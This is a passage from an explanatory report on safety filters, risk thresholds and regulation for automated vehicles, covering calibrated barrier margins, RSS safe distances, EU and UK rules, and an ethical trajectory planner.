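Without a filter, 904 episodes ended in a collision. None of the filters allowed a collision, so the remaining failures were all in keeping a safe following distance. The barrier rule with all eight models and no calibration did better than Zhou and colleagues' online method, though they emphasise that method's 19.9-point gain over the one-model barrier rule. Calibration did help in a separate test that changed only the margin, raising the share of safe episodes from 83.0% to 87.6%. Adapting the margin may add little, since a well-chosen fixed margin kept 162 of 180 episodes safe in another test, compared with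 158 for the adaptive filter.

The study also shows that an average error rate can mislead. The calibrated margin covered 97% of errors on separate single steps, but in each of 120 full episodes, the largest error exceeded it. The model assumed that the lead car would hold its speed. When that car braked at 4 m/s², the predicted speed was off by 0.4 m/s after a tenth of a second, more than four times the margin. Over 97% of the misses occurred while the lead car was changing speed, so the filter was reliable during ordinary cruising but not when the car ahead braked.

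One version of the filter used emergency braking on 1,224 of 90,000 steps, and on 812 of those even full braking failed the check, so no safe choice remained. By a rough calculation, this happens because full braking at about 4 m/s² reduces the required gap by 6 m each second, so if the car is closing on the one ahead at more than 6 m/s, the actual gap shrinks faster than the required one. A larger error allowance does not help at that point because the car cannot brake any harder.

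Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simulated cruise control, used a small set of models, and gave the filter exact positions and speeds. They claim no guarantee for the running system.

### Guarantees for each step or each trip

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, object that online conformal methods control only the average. Their filter starts with a wide margin known to be safe and reduces it only once there is enough evidence. To test whether a smaller margin is exceeded less than 10% of the time, the filter starts a score at 1, then multiplies it by 1.05 for each step within the margin and by 0.55 for each step outside it. It accepts the margin when the score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. If the margin is exceeded at least 10% of the time throughout, the chance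 that the filter ever accepts it is at most 5%.

The resulting guarantee limits the risk at every step, but it requires a known bound on how quickly that risk can rise as conditions change. In a simulated maze, the least cautious version used 52–61% of the widest margin on average, and the robot took 51–52 s, compared with 54.4 s at the widest margin. The tests allowed a 30% chance per step of breaking the barrier condition. That is too high to usefully limit the risk over a whole trip, since the chance of at least one violation in ten steps could be as high as 97%.

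*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tests whole trips with the filter running. By its formula, 300 trips without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 99% of future trips will be safe, if they start under the same conditions. The same confidence that at most one trip in a million will fail would require about three million trips without a failure.

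### What each view relies on instead

Designers can widen a separate override's margins to allow for errors in its model. For example, a car whose filter always assumes wet-road braking also stops in time in the rain. The eight-model barrier rule in the cruise-control study shows that this can work well. But the designer has to know which quantities may be wrong, because a margin for weak braking does not protect a car from a hole in the road.

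Designers who prefer an explicit risk budget can reserve part of it for model error. If a trip has a risk budget of 1% and the model is wrong on 0.5% of trips, only the other 0.5% is left for ordinary driving. A large prediction error may mean the reserve is already used up, so the car should switch to a stricter filter or stop. The car has to adjust the budget in response to measured errors, because a wrong model can keep predicting low risk until the car crashes. The 0.5% is also hard to justify without data from many trips in varied conditions.

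A more robust policy keeps a larger safety margin than the filter requires, which helps if the filter fails. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), more pessimism during learning kept a simulated cart and pole within their constraints without a significant loss of performance. Such caution is most valuable when the policy and monitor learn from different data, because they are then less likely to fail in the same situations.

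Operational risk managers would act before the model fails. Slowing down is a good first step because it helps against many kinds of error. A car travelling at 5 m/s instead of 10 m/s needs a quarter of the braking force to stop within 10 m, and it has twice as long to react to a hazard that nobody listed. The car still needs a warning and somewhere safe to go. Rain or rising prediction errors may provide the warning, but a hole in a dry, familiar road may come without one.

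## How much risk to allow, and who decides

Every run-time limit contains a number that someone chose. It may be the 1% in a chance constraint, a penalty that treats a crash as 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, or the braking rate assumed by a filter. Engineers can work out what follows from that number, such as how often the car will stop and how many crashes to expect, but not how many crashes are acceptable. The three main ways to decide what is acceptable are a rule of proper conduct, a target for harm per hour or mile, and a comparison with a competent human driver. Recent laws on automated vehicles combine all three.

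### A rule of proper conduct

A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore conclude that a self-driving car should aim never to cause an accident, rather than never to be in one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. They developed it at Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

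The best-known formula gives the safe distance behind another car. It assumes that the car in front brakes at up to B. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. If v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front, the safe distance is

d = max { 0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B) }.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 m. If the gap falls below that, the car behind may do anything for half a second except accelerate harder than 2 m/s². It must then brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way will never hit the one in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder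 than B.

RSS therefore works as a safety filter for any policy, with the formula as its monitor and braking as its fallback. In traffic, the filter computes a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a study of the model's logic, notes that the filter's response may be undesirable for comfort and fuel efficiency.

The rule still needs numbers, and the safe distance depends heavily on them:

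| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| No limit | 54 m |

The last row is based on the assumption that the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this assumption would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Choosing 8 m/s² instead of 10 means accepting some risk without stating how much, as does choosing the braking bound in a worst-case filter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, and suggest that the values could differ for wet or icy roads.

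The proof also assumes that the car knows where everything is. For errors in sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn to a numerical target.

### A target for harm per hour

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the death rate of human driving at one per million hours and assumes that society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer, which means one death per billion hours. That target is based on the fatality rate of airbags and on aviation standards.

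*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, gives a less demanding figure in a footnote. It suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

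The table applies these rates to a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day. The last column, explained in the next part, gives the testing needed to demonstrate each rate.

| Deaths per hour | Origin | Expected deaths in the fleet | Test hours without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Estimate for human drivers | 37 a year | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | EU footnote | 3.7 a year | 30 million |
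| 1 in 1 billion | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | one in 27 years | 3 billion |

A risk target set per hour, like the EU figure, favours slow vehicles. If two cars exactly meet that figure, one averaging 15 mph has twice the risk per mile of one averaging 30 mph.

A target for a fleet is also little help in setting the threshold inside a run-time limit. Suppose one crash in 100 kills somebody. The EU figure then allows one crash in 100,000 hours. At ten decisions a second, that averages about three crashes per ten billion decisions, a rate far too low for a learned risk predictor to distinguish reliably from zero. The designer would have to set the threshold some other way and then check whether the whole vehicle meets the target.

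### Why test driving cannot show that a car meets the target

If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each hour, and the hours are independent, it gets through n hours without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show a rate below one in ten million hours, a manufacturer would therefore need about 30 million hours without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night would take 34 years. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours.

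Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument with a weaker standard of proof. They estimate that verifying their own target would take a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. But a car that just missed the target would have about a 37% chance of completing that distance without a death, so 95% confidence would require 90 billion miles. They add that miles on empty roads are weak evidence.

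Simulation does not remove the difficulty. They argue that a simulator may correctly predict one policy's crash rate and still be wrong about the next, because the new policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers but that simulated drivers ignore.

A run-time limit can make it easier to show that a system is safe, because engineers can measure each part of the risk separately. Suppose the policy makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 1,000 hours, the filter misses one such mistake in 1,000, and one miss in ten kills somebody. The combined rate is one death in ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses no more than one mistake in 1,000, engineers need to provoke about 3,000 mistakes with no misses, which is feasible on a test track or in simulation. However, the provoked mistakes must resemble real ones, and all three rates must hold under the same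 conditions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same idea for sensing, with at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensors. Mud or fog that affects both subsystems would undermine that claim.

### As safe as a competent driver

Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers avoids having to name an acceptable number of deaths, but someone still has to choose which drivers to compare them with. The law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, reports that everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human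 drivers in general, but disagreed about anything beyond that.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose drunk, tired or distracted people do 10% of all driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the other drivers' rate. A car that matched the average would crash nearly twice as often as a careful driver.

The UK Government proposes to hold automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and rejects a numerical target for now. Britain has too few automated vehicles to produce statistically significant results, crash rates vary between types of road, and the results would arrive only after the decision to allow a vehicle on the road. The government proposes to assess behaviour instead, including how well a vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather.

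This is easier to test, but it assumes that a car that behaves like a careful driver will also crash as rarely as one. A learned policy might pass every behavioural test and still fail in a way that no careful driver would. The standard is also vague. People in government-commissioned workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete reference, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

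The best evidence the consultation cites comes from Waymo, which operates driverless cars in the United States. Waymo's peer-reviewed research covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. The UK Government treats this as a comparison with average drivers and warns that it may not apply to other companies. The mileage is also too small to show that the death rate is lower than with human drivers. At 30 mph, it amounts to 1.9 million hours, so even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.6 deaths per million hours, which is above the estimate for human drivers.

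### What the law requires

The EU regulation, which is in force, defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking accident data and careful human driving into account. An approval authority then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

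The regulation is much more exact about some of the things a vehicle must do while driving. If another vehicle cuts in, for example, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the braking deceleration, ρ the time needed to start braking and τ the time needed to reach full braking. For most vehicles, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 s and τ is 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 s, or about 27 m. If passengers are standing, β falls to 2.4 m/s² and the distance rises to about 60 m, because hard braking could injure them. This is a conduct rule like RSS, but with the numbers filled in. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in.

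Other requirements correspond to parts of a safety filter:

- If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. It may not give up on braking because a crash is certain, as Uber's software did.
- When the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain, or a fault stops it from driving itself, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre". This means slowing to a stop in the safest possible place, normally at no more than 4 m/s².
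- It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone, which makes the fallback a latched one.

Under the performance requirements, the manufacturer can produce this behaviour with a separate filter, a cautious policy or both. The requirements also don't set a probability of harm at which the vehicle must intervene. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March but did not change the footnote on deaths per hour. It added requirements for automated parking so that manufacturers can sell vehicles with that feature in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

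The United Nations rules rely less on fixed thresholds. The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a global technical regulation and a corresponding UN regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UK consultation, written before the vote, gave early 2027 as the expected date for the UN regulation to come into force. The draft called for safety at least equivalent to that of "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers have to support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The drafts depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

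In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the "competent and careful" standard. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that the proposal allows either a reference driver or a list of behaviours. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two manufacturers could justify quite different limits.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and to make roads safer overall. The government will consider these principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The ten draft principles include responding to hazards proactively, keeping safe margins in bad weather, and having a strategy for when the vehicle may exceed its limits. None sets a numerical run-time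 limit. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full framework should be ready by late 2027.

### Sharing the risk between people

A car can meet an overall risk target and still put some people at greater risk. Suppose a new vehicle prevents ten passenger deaths but causes five cyclist deaths. This would count against the vehicle under the draft British principles, which aim to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. The EU regulation forbids putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside it. It also forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when some risk to life is unavoidable.

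*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turns such principles into a working planner. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, but not on age or sex.

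The planner first discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available. It then ranks the rest by comfort, progress and a weighted sum of risk terms:

- the average risk across all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- a discount on the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

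Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner gave pedestrians and cyclists clearly lower risks than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more. Harm in the simulated accidents followed broadly the same pattern, but there were few accidents to compare, and for some people outside the car the total harm was similar under the selfish planner and theirs.

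The results depend on a simplified model that includes only uncertainty about where other people will go and leaves out errors in detecting them. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the tests. That term is also difficult to apply, since a car can hardly tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

The equality term has a more basic flaw. Suppose a car is passing a cyclist, and three paths are equally comfortable and fast and have the same worst possible harm. (These risks are invented.)

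| Path | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.55% | 0.1% | 0.65% |
| C | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0 | 0.6% |

With equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues used in their tests, the planner picks C. Choosing B over A is defensible because it protects the cyclist, though it leaves the passenger somewhat worse off. Choosing C over B harms the passenger further and helps nobody. A smaller weight on equality would prevent this, as would a rule against any path that is worse for someone and better for no one.

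The cap on risk applies to each planned path separately, so, like other per-step limits, it does not limit the risk of a whole journey. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) addresses whose risk a planner should minimise and proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the cap open. They want society to agree on both, but they also want to give users some choice. These aims conflict because, according to research they cite, passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them at all costs. If owners could set the weights, many might choose ones close to the selfish planner's, and the cyclists they passed would have no say.
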